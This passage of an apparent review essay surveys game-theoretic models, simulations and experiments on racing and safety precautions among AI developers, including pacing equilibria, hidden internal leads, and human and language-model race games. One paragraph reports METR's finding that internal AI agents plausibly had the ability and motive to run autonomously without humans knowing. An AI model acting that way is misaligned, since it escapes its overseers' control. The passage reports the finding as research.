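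More trust can close such a gap even if news travels no faster. With the original numbers and a detection rate of 1, a firm becomes willing to stop first if it raises its estimate that its rival is rational from 8 percent to just over 11 percent. If the estimate is below about 5 percent, the firm won't stop even with instant detection. Monitoring can raise trust by providing evidence beforehand that a rival would honour a stop, which makes both kinds of stopping easier. It can also report the rival's stop sooner, though faster reports also reduce what a firm loses by waiting for them.

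## Models in which a developer can slow down and speed up again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so it can't respond if its rival continues. Fudenberg and Koh drop that restriction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written amid public calls from AI companies to pace development. Firms in this model can slow down, watch what their rival does and speed up again. A laggard that sees the leader slow down therefore has to consider how the leader would respond to an attempt to overtake it.

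### A safety threshold that keeps rising

At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the progress it has made since. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't make a firm safe at once, because its existing system stays dangerous until the threshold rises to that system's level.

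A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at a rate of e^(α*A* − β*B*), where α is larger than β. Development costs nothing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β. If both pace, moving exactly with the threshold, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but without danger.

As in *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a laggard adds no danger by catching up.

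### Catching up without overtaking

Fudenberg and Koh study a pacing strategy that tells each firm what to do in every situation:

- A firm that is behind races until it is level.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever serves it best, given that the laggard is racing. It may slow to the threshold's speed, or pause if it is above the threshold, and let the laggard catch up.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they are above it, they pause until it reaches them, unless they are so far above that waiting isn't worthwhile.

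A laggard that has caught up can't take the lead. As soon as it edges ahead, the former leader is behind and starts racing. Neither firm can exceed a speed of 1, so no gap opens. The laggard must therefore choose between racing level with the other firm and joint pacing. If it prefers joint pacing, it slows down too. In the invented race, the laggard could gain by cutting corners because the leader had no chance to respond.

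In this model, a laggard that races while the leader slows down can be taking a step towards joint restraint, though an outsider might conclude that it was exploiting the leader's caution. The laggard has a reason to hurry, because the leader may be willing to wait only if the gap is small.

### When racing, pacing or both can last

Whether the pacing strategy is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as the actual race, in which the hazard may grow. Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

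The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace instead of racing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. A firm would then abandon pacing even if its rival responded instantly, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.

The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the profit growth that a leader gives up when it paces while its rival keeps racing. If the effective hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that will never slow. Racing in every situation is then not an equilibrium, while pacing is.

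Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The danger is great enough for a firm to prefer joint pacing, but not great enough to make slowing worthwhile if the rival keeps racing. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, where β measures the harm from a rival's progress. If that harm were negligible, a firm's choice would hardly depend on what it expected its rival to do.

Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

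These results assume that firms respond only to the current situation. If they can also respond to the past, a threat to race forever after any breach can support pacing. But firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. With a constant hazard between the cutoffs, and α larger than the hazard and the discount rate combined, the firms can take turns racing beyond the threshold in equilibrium. Both then earn more than they would by pacing.

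### The same slowdown under two expectations

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A race starting at the threshold has a 33 percent chance of ending in disaster within half a period and an 80 percent chance within a full period.

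For two level firms on the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.4 times current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9), or about 0.345 times current profit, so both firms would rather pace.

Suppose the leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and the laggard is at 0.10. If the leader slows to 0.5 while the laggard races, they draw level after 0.2 periods. The next table gives the value of each scenario to each firm, as a multiple of that firm's starting profit. The laggard's values follow from the paper's payoff formula.

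| Course of events | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Leader slows, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.428 |

If the leader expects both firms to pace once they are level, it slows down, and neither firm is ever in danger again. If it expects the laggard to keep racing, it keeps racing too, because its payoff from slowing down (0.3396) is lower than its payoff from racing (0.3448). Slowing down would gain it only 0.2 periods of safety. Its profit would also stay flat during that time, because the laggard's progress would cancel out the benefit of its own. In a race, its profit would grow by 22 percent.

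In both cases, the laggard gains from the leader's slowdown and races until it is level. The leader therefore can't tell from the race to catch up whether the laggard will slow down afterwards, and has to judge that in some other way.

By the paper's formulas, a leader on the threshold is willing to wait only if its lead is no more than about 0.29. With a larger lead, it would have to slow for longer before joint pacing began, so it races forever. If the effective hazard were above the upper cutoff, the leader would wait however far behind the laggard was.

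With these settings, even firms that are level with each other keep racing if they are more than about 0.6 above the threshold. At that distance, there is about a 90% chance that a disaster would strike before the threshold reached them, so they have little left to lose.

### How a hidden lead grows

In the models described so far, each firm always knows how capable its rival is. In practice, a company can use a new AI model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers, 20 of whom clearly addressed what companies would do with AI models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only four expected a public release. One participant thought that companies would keep their strongest models and sell cheaper ones distilled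 from them, partly to stop others from copying the originals.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a new capability, its rival can't see it, and the capability produces neither profit nor danger. The firms start level, and both have been pacing.

If one firm secretly starts racing, then for a time *L* its rival keeps seeing releases consistent with pacing. The secret racer gains 1 − *g* on its rival per unit of time, so it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but both firms are now moving at full speed, so the secret racer keeps its lead, and the extra profit that comes with it, until a disaster occurs.

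If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't last at any lag, because a firm would abandon it even if its rival found out at once. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at every lag, because the added danger of racing ahead outweighs the whole gain in profit, even if the rival never finds out.

When the hazard is between the cutoffs, the threat of a race keeps both firms pacing, but only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, *L*\*. At that lag, racing secretly is worth exactly as much as pacing. This result requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff. The growing hazard in the earlier example eventually reaches it, so the table below uses a constant hazard and keeps the other settings.

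| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | pacing can't last at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | pacing can last at any lag | – |

At a hazard of 0.9, a lag of 0.61 periods lets a secret racer build a lead of 0.30. When the race becomes open, the secret racer earns about 36 percent more than it would if the firms were level. These lags don't translate directly into months. If firms discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, one period would last 30 years.

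A high hazard makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If there is any lag, racing is also an equilibrium for two firms that are level, because when only one slows down, its rival still determines the danger.

In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news of a rival's stop can make joint stopping harder, because firms that doubt each other prefer to wait for confirmation. Here neither firm doubts the other's rationality, and a shorter lag can only make pacing easier to sustain.

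### Looking inside before release

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. The evaluation organisation METR has tried something similar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models. The assessment ended on 16 March and METR published the report on 19 May, so the information was already two months old when rivals could read it.

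METR also concluded that these internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running autonomously on a small scale without humans knowing. That casts doubt on the assumption that a model is harmless until its release. If internal models are dangerous, racing in secret puts both firms at risk sooner. The earlier risk makes a secret race less attractive to start, but it also gives the rival less time to respond before a disaster.

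Regulators currently can't independently determine what internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for disclosing information about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, both in public documents and in private reports to regulators. A private report would shorten a rival's detection lag only if the regulator passed on what it learned.

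Publishing the research itself would disclose much more than revealing how capable a model is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none of them can get ahead and each bears the full danger its research adds. The paper cautions that any delay in publishing restores a lab's head start, and that foreign rivals could also use the findings.

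### What would let the laggard run past

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader's readiness to race again protects it when it slows down. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the laggard has just drawn level on the threshold. Pacing is worth 0.400 to the laggard. Racing is worth 0.345 if the leader responds at once, but 0.417 if the leader keeps pacing regardless. The laggard therefore stays level unless the leader would keep pacing, in which case the laggard overtakes. This overtaking is exploitation, because the laggard would also race against a fast leader.

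A slow response by the leader has the same effect as a hidden lead. With these numbers, overtaking is worthwhile if the leader needs more than 0.61 periods to notice and return to full speed.

The model assumes that development is free. Adding an ordinary running cost would encourage caution. If developing at full speed used up 10 percent of profit, and slower development proportionally less, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. A cost of restarting would discourage caution. A leader that had dismissed staff or given up computing power might respond too late or not at all, so a laggard could pass it.

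Having more than two firms does not in itself let a laggard overtake its rivals. If every firm races whenever it is behind, all the others will match any firm that edges ahead. But one firm that refuses to pace is enough to restart the race, and the temptation to refuse may grow with the number of firms, as it does in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where labs can't respond to each other, each lab spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability research if there are two labs, 50 percent if there are three and 95 percent, the maximum, if there are four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

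The firms also agree on how great the hazard is. A laggard that estimated it at 0.4 instead of 0.9 would value joint racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it would keep racing after drawing level. In this model the leader would then race too, because holding back wouldn't reduce the danger. If every developer's work added to the danger, the leader might prefer to hold back and let the laggard pass.

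A laggard might also think its own methods are safer than the leader's. Tan calls the resulting extra reason to deploy first a "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the laggard's estimates of its own and the leader's chances of deploying safely. If the laggard puts its own chance at 80 percent and the leader's at 70 percent, and regards a catastrophe as ten times as bad as the prize is good, the premium is worth as much as the whole prize. Visible caution by the leader can remove this reason to overtake if it convinces the laggard that the leader is just as safe.

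Nobody in Fudenberg and Koh's model controls safety progress. If the threshold rose only because the leader spent its resources on safety research, the leader would have to give up some of that work to race again. A laggard that did no safety research could benefit from the leader's work and overtake it, unless the leader was willing to let safety progress slow.

The effect of faster safety progress also depends on how safety works in the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress raises the speed at which firms can develop without danger, so they gain less by racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, no speed is free of danger, and labs respond to better safety research by racing faster. A 25 percent increase in the productivity of that research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. Instead, they raise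 their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

The assumption that developers have equal top speeds matters as much as any of these, because a laggard that could develop faster than the leader could pass it even if the leader responded at once. Growing computing power can also shorten the time a leader has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to halt capability work for 24 months. If the laggard secretly resumes in month 12, it catches up with the paused leader in 8.61 months, so a leader that takes ten months to detect the breach will have lost its lead before it starts to respond.

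## Computer simulations of careful and careless developers

In evolutionary game theory, developers copy each other instead of working out their best response to a rival, as they do in the models so far. A computer simulates a population of developers who race in pairs, each with a fixed strategy such as always taking precautions. Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. Occasionally, one tries a strategy at random. The simulation calculates the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

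Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this method to AI in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), and *To regulate or not* is a later version of the same work. Both papers calculate the long-run shares from the copying probabilities. Some later extensions simulate developers one by one instead.

### The race and its strategies

Two developers race over many rounds under these rules:

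- A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe one works *s* times as fast.
- In each round the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays a cost *c*.
- The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and a tie splits it.
- A developer that always cuts corners has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance is proportionally smaller if it cuts them only some of the time.
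- In each round there is a chance *f* that outsiders discover an unsafe developer's conduct. It then earns nothing from the market that round but can still win the prize.

An always-safe developer takes precautions whatever its rival does, and an always-unsafe one never takes them. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round, so it reacts one round late. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy that starts with an unsafe round and then copies its rival in the same way.

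### How careless developers overtake careful ones

The next table uses the paper's formulas and usual values: *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *B* is 10,000. The chance of disaster is 55 percent, and outsiders never discover unsafe work. A safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish the short race and a million to finish the long one. Payoffs are averages per round.

| Developer and rival | Short race | Long race |
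|---|---|---|
| Two careful developers, of either kind | 51.0 each | 1.01 each |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 68.6 | 1.09 |
| Always unsafe, against conditionally safe | 68.4 | 0.91 |
| Always unsafe, against always unsafe | 34.7 | 0.90 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conditionally safe, against always unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the short race, two careful developers split the prize, so each earns 50 per round from it and 1 more from the market. An always-unsafe developer facing a careful one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. It averages 68.6 per round even with a 55 percent chance of losing everything. With the paper's usual setting for how strongly payoffs influence copying, a developer earning 51 that compares itself with one earning 68.6 copies the other's strategy 85 percent of the time. Carelessness therefore spreads,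 although developers earn only 34.7 each when all of them are careless.

Conditional safety hardly helps in this race. After one careful round, the developer is half a step behind. Its rival never slows down and luck plays no part, so the developer stays behind and loses the whole prize. Responding one round late is enough to lose here, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that responded at once could keep a laggard from passing.

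In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so almost all the money comes from the market. Two careful developers earn 1.01 each, but an always-unsafe developer earns 1.09 against an always-safe rival, so others copy it. Against a conditionally safe rival it earns only 0.91, and its strategy doesn't spread, because its market share falls from 60 percent to half once the rival becomes careless too. With these numbers, the threat of retaliation stops carelessness from spreading only when the chance of disaster is between about 50 and 58 percent. Below that range a lone careless developer gains even against a rival that retaliates, and above it the danger deters carelessness without any retaliation.

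### Short races and long ones

A strategy tends to take over when it earns more in a population split evenly between it and the alternative. In a short race, both kinds of careful developer pass this test against careless ones only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

which is 78 percent when *s* is 1.5. But careful developers as a group already earn more than careless ones when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent. Between those limits, carelessness spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were careful. In one of the examples that Han and colleagues give, the population spends 81 percent of its time on the always-unsafe strategy when *p* is 75 percent, and none when *p* is 90 percent.

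More competitors make this worse. With five developers in each race, the limit rises from 78 to 94 percent, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which studies rewards and sanctions in the same kind of race, also reports that adding a conditional strategy doesn't improve safety.

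In a short race, copying a rival's last move comes too late, but an agreement made beforehand might still work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who can act independently or sign a binding agreement to be safe, with sanctions for breaking it. It finds that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short-race scenarios it considers.

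Han and colleagues conclude that in long races, reciprocity is enough to keep developers working safely, even when outsiders rarely discover unsafe work. If outsiders never discover it, the formulas favour always-safe developers when *p* is above 64 percent, and conditionally safe developers when *p* is above just 25 percent.

The second figure, a limit of 25 percent, is too low because the formula for a conditionally safe developer's payoff against a careless rival leaves out the risk of disaster, even though that developer cuts corners in every round but the first. Including the risk raises the limit to about 50 percent. Conditional safety still beats unconditional safety in a long race, but by much less than the paper implies.

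*To regulate or not* also recommends encouraging risk-taking in some long races, because careless developers would earn more on average. Its measure of social welfare counts only the developers' payoffs, so the recommendation does not account for harm to anyone else.

Shared harm favors carelessness in this model, although in several earlier ones it gave a developer a reason to answer caution with caution. If a disaster also wipes out the careful rival's earnings, always-safe developers need *p* to be above 74 percent instead of 64 percent in a long race. Developers copy whoever earns more, so damage to a careful rival makes carelessness look better by comparison. A developer that worked out its own best response would not be swayed by this comparison.

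### When outsiders can see the shortcuts

In a short race, it makes almost no difference whether outsiders discover unsafe work, because a careless developer who is caught loses only a little market income and can still win the full prize. Discovery matters a great deal in a long race. If outsiders discover unsafe work half the time, always-safe developers win out no matter how small the chance of disaster, because they get the whole market whenever their rival is exposed. They also do better than conditionally safe developers, who would copy an unsafe rival and be exposed along with it.

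With the same payoffs, a rival's caution can encourage corner-cutting. In a long race with a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of discovery, a developer facing a careful rival earns 1.09 by cutting corners and 1.01 by being careful. If the rival is careless, being careful earns more (1.80 versus 1.36) because the developer can wait for the rival to be caught. The developer therefore gains from cutting corners only when its rival is careful, which makes caution a strategic substitute. With this chance of disaster, the pattern holds when the chance of discovery is between about 39 and 54 percent.

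None of the three strategies cuts corners only against careful rivals. A developer that did so would do at least as well as either unconditional strategy, whichever of the two it faced, but the strategy can't spread in the model because no developer can try it. This is part of the reason the model doesn't show caution inviting risk. The omission matters less when discovery is impossible. In that case, with the other values in the table, whenever cutting corners is the better choice against a careful rival, it is also the better choice against a careless one, in both short and long races. A careless developer then exploits its rival's caution but would cut corners without it.

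*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) varies how accurately outsiders can tell whether a company is being safe. Companies offer safe or unsafe products, and users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow free but worthless reviews, or pay for reports that are usually right. In the main example, a company earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs it 0.1, and the paid reports are 90 percent accurate. If all users follow those reports, a safe company earns 0.26 per user and an unsafe one 0.04. With the same earnings and safety cost, the safe company earns more only if the reports are right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

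Once nearly all products are safe, users stop checking, because a user who adopts everything gets 0.4, while one who pays for reports gets only 0.26. Unsafe companies then enter the market and profit from the trust that safe ones built, until checking becomes worthwhile again. But 38.6 percent of the starting mixes that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried led instead to a population with only unsafe products and no users.

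This supports keeping safety conduct visible to customers, and continuing to check it after a good record makes checking seem unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the companies in this model don't race or adjust their safety to each other's.

### Developers with more rivals and more influence

In the basic model, any developer may race or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places always-safe and always-unsafe developers in networks, where each races and copies only its neighbours. A grid in which every developer has four neighbours gives almost the same results as the basic model. But in networks where a few developers, called hubs, have many more links than the rest, unsafe conduct is much less common in short races.

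The payoffs may explain this. When the chances of disaster and discovery are both 50 percent, a careless hub earns 75.6 from each careful neighbour, but its success leads the neighbours to copy it, and then it earns only 38.3 from each. A careful hub whose neighbours copy it continues to earn 51 from each.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In short races where safety is better for the group, this shifts much of the remaining population towards safety. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe (0.1 percent of the population) is usually enough to convert everyone, even where the developers would earn more by taking risks, which is a drawback.

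A conspicuously careful developer therefore makes others more careful in these simulations, the opposite of what the claim about visible caution predicts. However, the others copy it because of its high payoff, which comes from taking part in many races. When the simulation divides each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the effect disappears. The effect also depends on a large population in which most developers compete with only a few others. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and nearly all of them compete with each other, which is closer to the basic model.

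### Agents that can look at their rival

A simulated developer that copies more successful developers doesn't consider why its rival is slow. It also learns from average payoffs, as if it had seen the results of many races, including those that ended in disaster. This may be a realistic assumption for faulty products, which are common enough for companies to learn from each other's failures, but nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

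In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a similar race. Before choosing, the models could see the previous moves and everyone's progress. Safe work moved a player forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. The market payoffs were the same as in the worked comparison, the prize was 100, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. Only a winner risked losing its earnings.

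The models played differently. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. The rival's previous move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, while the gap in progress best predicted GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work in 20 percent of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent, respectively.

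These differences don't isolate a response to caution, because the players' own earlier choices determined who was ahead. A model's general tendency to take risks is therefore mixed up with the effect of its position. The choices also depended heavily on wording. Telling a model that the executive it played was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised its share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

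Pham and colleagues also tested whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The model is small and old, so its errors are weak evidence of how well Claude Opus 5 followed the race, but they show that sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model understands the game.

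A model that understood the game could not have mistaken a rival's caution for weakness, because all players have the same ability and the rules state the speed of safe and unsafe work. A rival that moves forward by 1 must have chosen to be careful. To test whether models make this mistake, a study would have to hide each player's ability and let the others guess it from their rival's pace.

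## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

Formulas and simulations show which response to a careful rival would be advantageous, but people may respond differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the simulated race of Han and colleagues into an online game in which two strangers played rival companies.

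The rules were the same as in the language models' races. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe work (1 step forward) and unsafe work (1.5 steps). Each earned 1 unit if both worked safely and 2 if neither did. If only one worked safely, that player earned 0.6 and the other earned 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

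The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely. After each round, the players saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so each learned whether the rival had been cautious only after the round was over.

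### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would work more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe work about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

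The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 percent of the time. But the groups played at different times, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

The findings relevant to a rival's caution are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. They come from regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

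Players were more likely to work unsafely if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was roughly level with the opponent and had just worked safely, the coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002), an odds ratio of about 1.8. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of working unsafely after a safe move by the opponent, the chance would be 65 percent after an unsafe one. For a player who had just worked unsafely, the coefficients give an odds ratio of about 2.7. Players were also more likely to switch to safe work if their opponent had just worked safely. On this evidence, the players' caution was a strategic complement.

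The size of the effect is uncertain. The regression planned in advance, which accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), an odds ratio of 1.3. The larger figure may partly reflect pairs that settled into a shared habit early.

A player's position in the race also mattered, but less clearly. When both players had just worked safely, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of unsafe work by 0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind rather than level raised the odds by about a third. Based on sums of the published coefficients, this effect changed with the player's own last move.

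| Previous round | Effect of one extra step of lead on the odds of unsafe work |
|---|---|
| Both worked safely | 26% lower |
| Only the opponent worked unsafely | 7% lower |
| Only the player worked unsafely | 19% higher |
| Both worked unsafely | 23% higher |

Players who had just been careful were more likely to cut corners if they were behind, while players who had just cut corners were more likely to do it again if they were ahead. The difference between these two patterns is statistically significant when the opponent had worked safely (p = 0.011). One possible reason is that a player gets ahead only by cutting corners more often than the opponent, so players who are ahead are more likely to be people who like taking risks.

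Being ahead has no clear effect if the regression leaves out these interactions. If it keeps them but leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks from −0.296 to −0.238 and is no longer significant. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the paper's evidence.

Being behind thus pushed careful players toward risk, while seeing a careful rival pushed them away from it. People took more risk when they were losing ground and when their rival was reckless, but on average they did not take more risk in response to a cautious rival.

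### What the payoffs encouraged

The game gave players a strong incentive to overtake a rival who was sure to stay careful. In a nine-round race, two players who always work safely tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them works unsafely once, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. People still tended to follow a safe move with a safe move, which counts against the idea that caution generally tempts rivals. However, they may have expected the opponent to retaliate.

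The game also gave players a reason, largely unrelated to catching up, to match a reckless rival. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could work unsafely at no risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always works unsafely, a player who also works unsafely in all nine rounds ties and can expect 6.8 units. A player who instead works safely only in the first round stays half a step behind, avoids the risk and earns 16.6 units.

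A rival's unsafe move therefore made a player more likely to lose, which made the player's own shortcuts less dangerous. This rule alone could produce some of the complementarity in the data. It also fits real companies poorly, because a developer that cuts corners and loses can still cause an accident or face a lawsuit.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with the three strategies from the simulations of Han and colleagues and a fourth that opens with an unsafe round and then copies the opponent's last move. When developers in the model reliably copy whichever strategy earns more, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent it is always working unsafely, at 60 percent it is opening unsafely and then copying, and at 90 percent it is opening safely and then copying.

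Always working safely is never an equilibrium, because a player who opens with one unsafe round and then copies the safe opponent stays half a step ahead. This player is the closest the model comes to a developer that exploits caution, but the model, like those simulations, has no strategy that cuts corners only against careful rivals.

The model's predictions are also much more extreme than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Pham and colleagues report that the version with reliable copying predicts unsafe work 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, whereas people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model comes closer when the simulated developers respond only weakly to earnings and often try a strategy at random. It is therefore a plausible account of how copying could sustain unsafe work, but weak evidence that people followed these four rules.

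A minority of players could also respond to a rival's caution by taking more risk, even if the average player doesn't. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, half mostly opened aggressively and then reciprocated, 39 percent opened cautiously, and about 6 percent reciprocated but also tried to catch up when behind. The boundaries between the types are blurry, and none consists specifically of people who cut corners because a rival was careful. Because only a few companies are at the frontier, one unusual competitor could matter more than the average.

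### A laggard behind a careful leader

The regression coefficients give a rough estimate that, for a player one step behind who has just worked safely, the odds of unsafe work are about 1.5 times as high after an unsafe move by the leader as after a safe one. Laggards, too, therefore appear to have been more likely to work safely after the leader did. But the estimate relies on an interaction coefficient of 0.218 with a standard error of 0.214, which is too imprecise to establish whether laggards responded differently from players who were level.

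A more basic obstacle is that the game could not produce a leader that had been careful from the start. All players had the same ability, so a player could take the lead only by working unsafely more often. Any leader that worked safely had cut corners earlier, and the laggard had seen it. The laggard might read the leader's latest safe move as an offer of a truce, or as an attempt to protect the prize from a setback.

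The leader's conduct was not randomly assigned. A rival might have played safe in response to the player's own earlier caution, and that same caution could also explain the player's next safe move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and warn against treating their coefficients as the causal effect of one round's move on the next.

A better test would give one randomly chosen player a head start to represent greater capability. The experimenters would set the leader's pace, careful in some races and fast in others, and show it to only half of the laggards. This would separate the laggards' response to the leader's caution from the effect of disclosing it.

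*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) describes an experiment by Schwerter in which participants learned how much a peer had earned, an amount fixed in advance. Those who saw higher earnings took more risk. If people respond to a rival's progress in the same way, a competitor trailing a slow leader would have a lower target and less reason to gamble. But in a race, a lower target can also make winning feasible.

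The test would also need a version in which a disaster hurts both players, since shared harm can reverse the trailing player's best response. In the existing experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had it.

Higher stakes would also help. Players received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5, and they had two minutes for each decision. In a company, managers, engineers, lawyers and investors all have a part in the choice to skip a round of testing, and some of them may resist it. They could make the company more careful than a lone player, but the far larger prize could make it less careful.

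### Tournaments with someone ahead

Economists have run many experiments on risk-taking in tournaments, where the best performer takes the prize. In most of them, a risky choice has a more variable result but endangers nobody. These experiments are still informative about laggards, because a player who is behind may need a lucky result to win.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two players who simultaneously choose between a safe and a risky strategy, where one player may start ahead. In their model, the choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. Their subjects mostly behaved as predicted.

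An invented example shows why these two things matter. The leader is 1 point ahead. A safe choice leaves a player's score unchanged, while a gamble adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability. The table gives the laggard's chance of winning.

| Laggard's choice | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles, with separate luck | Leader gambles, with the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 0% | 50% | 50% |
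| Gambles | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The laggard wants to do the opposite of what the leader does. If the leader plays safe, the laggard can win only by gambling. If the leader gambles, the laggard does better to play safe and hope the gamble fails. A leader's caution therefore encourages the laggard to take risks in this contest, where risk affects only who wins. The size of the lead limits this effect, since a 2-point gamble cannot catch a safe leader who is 3 points ahead.

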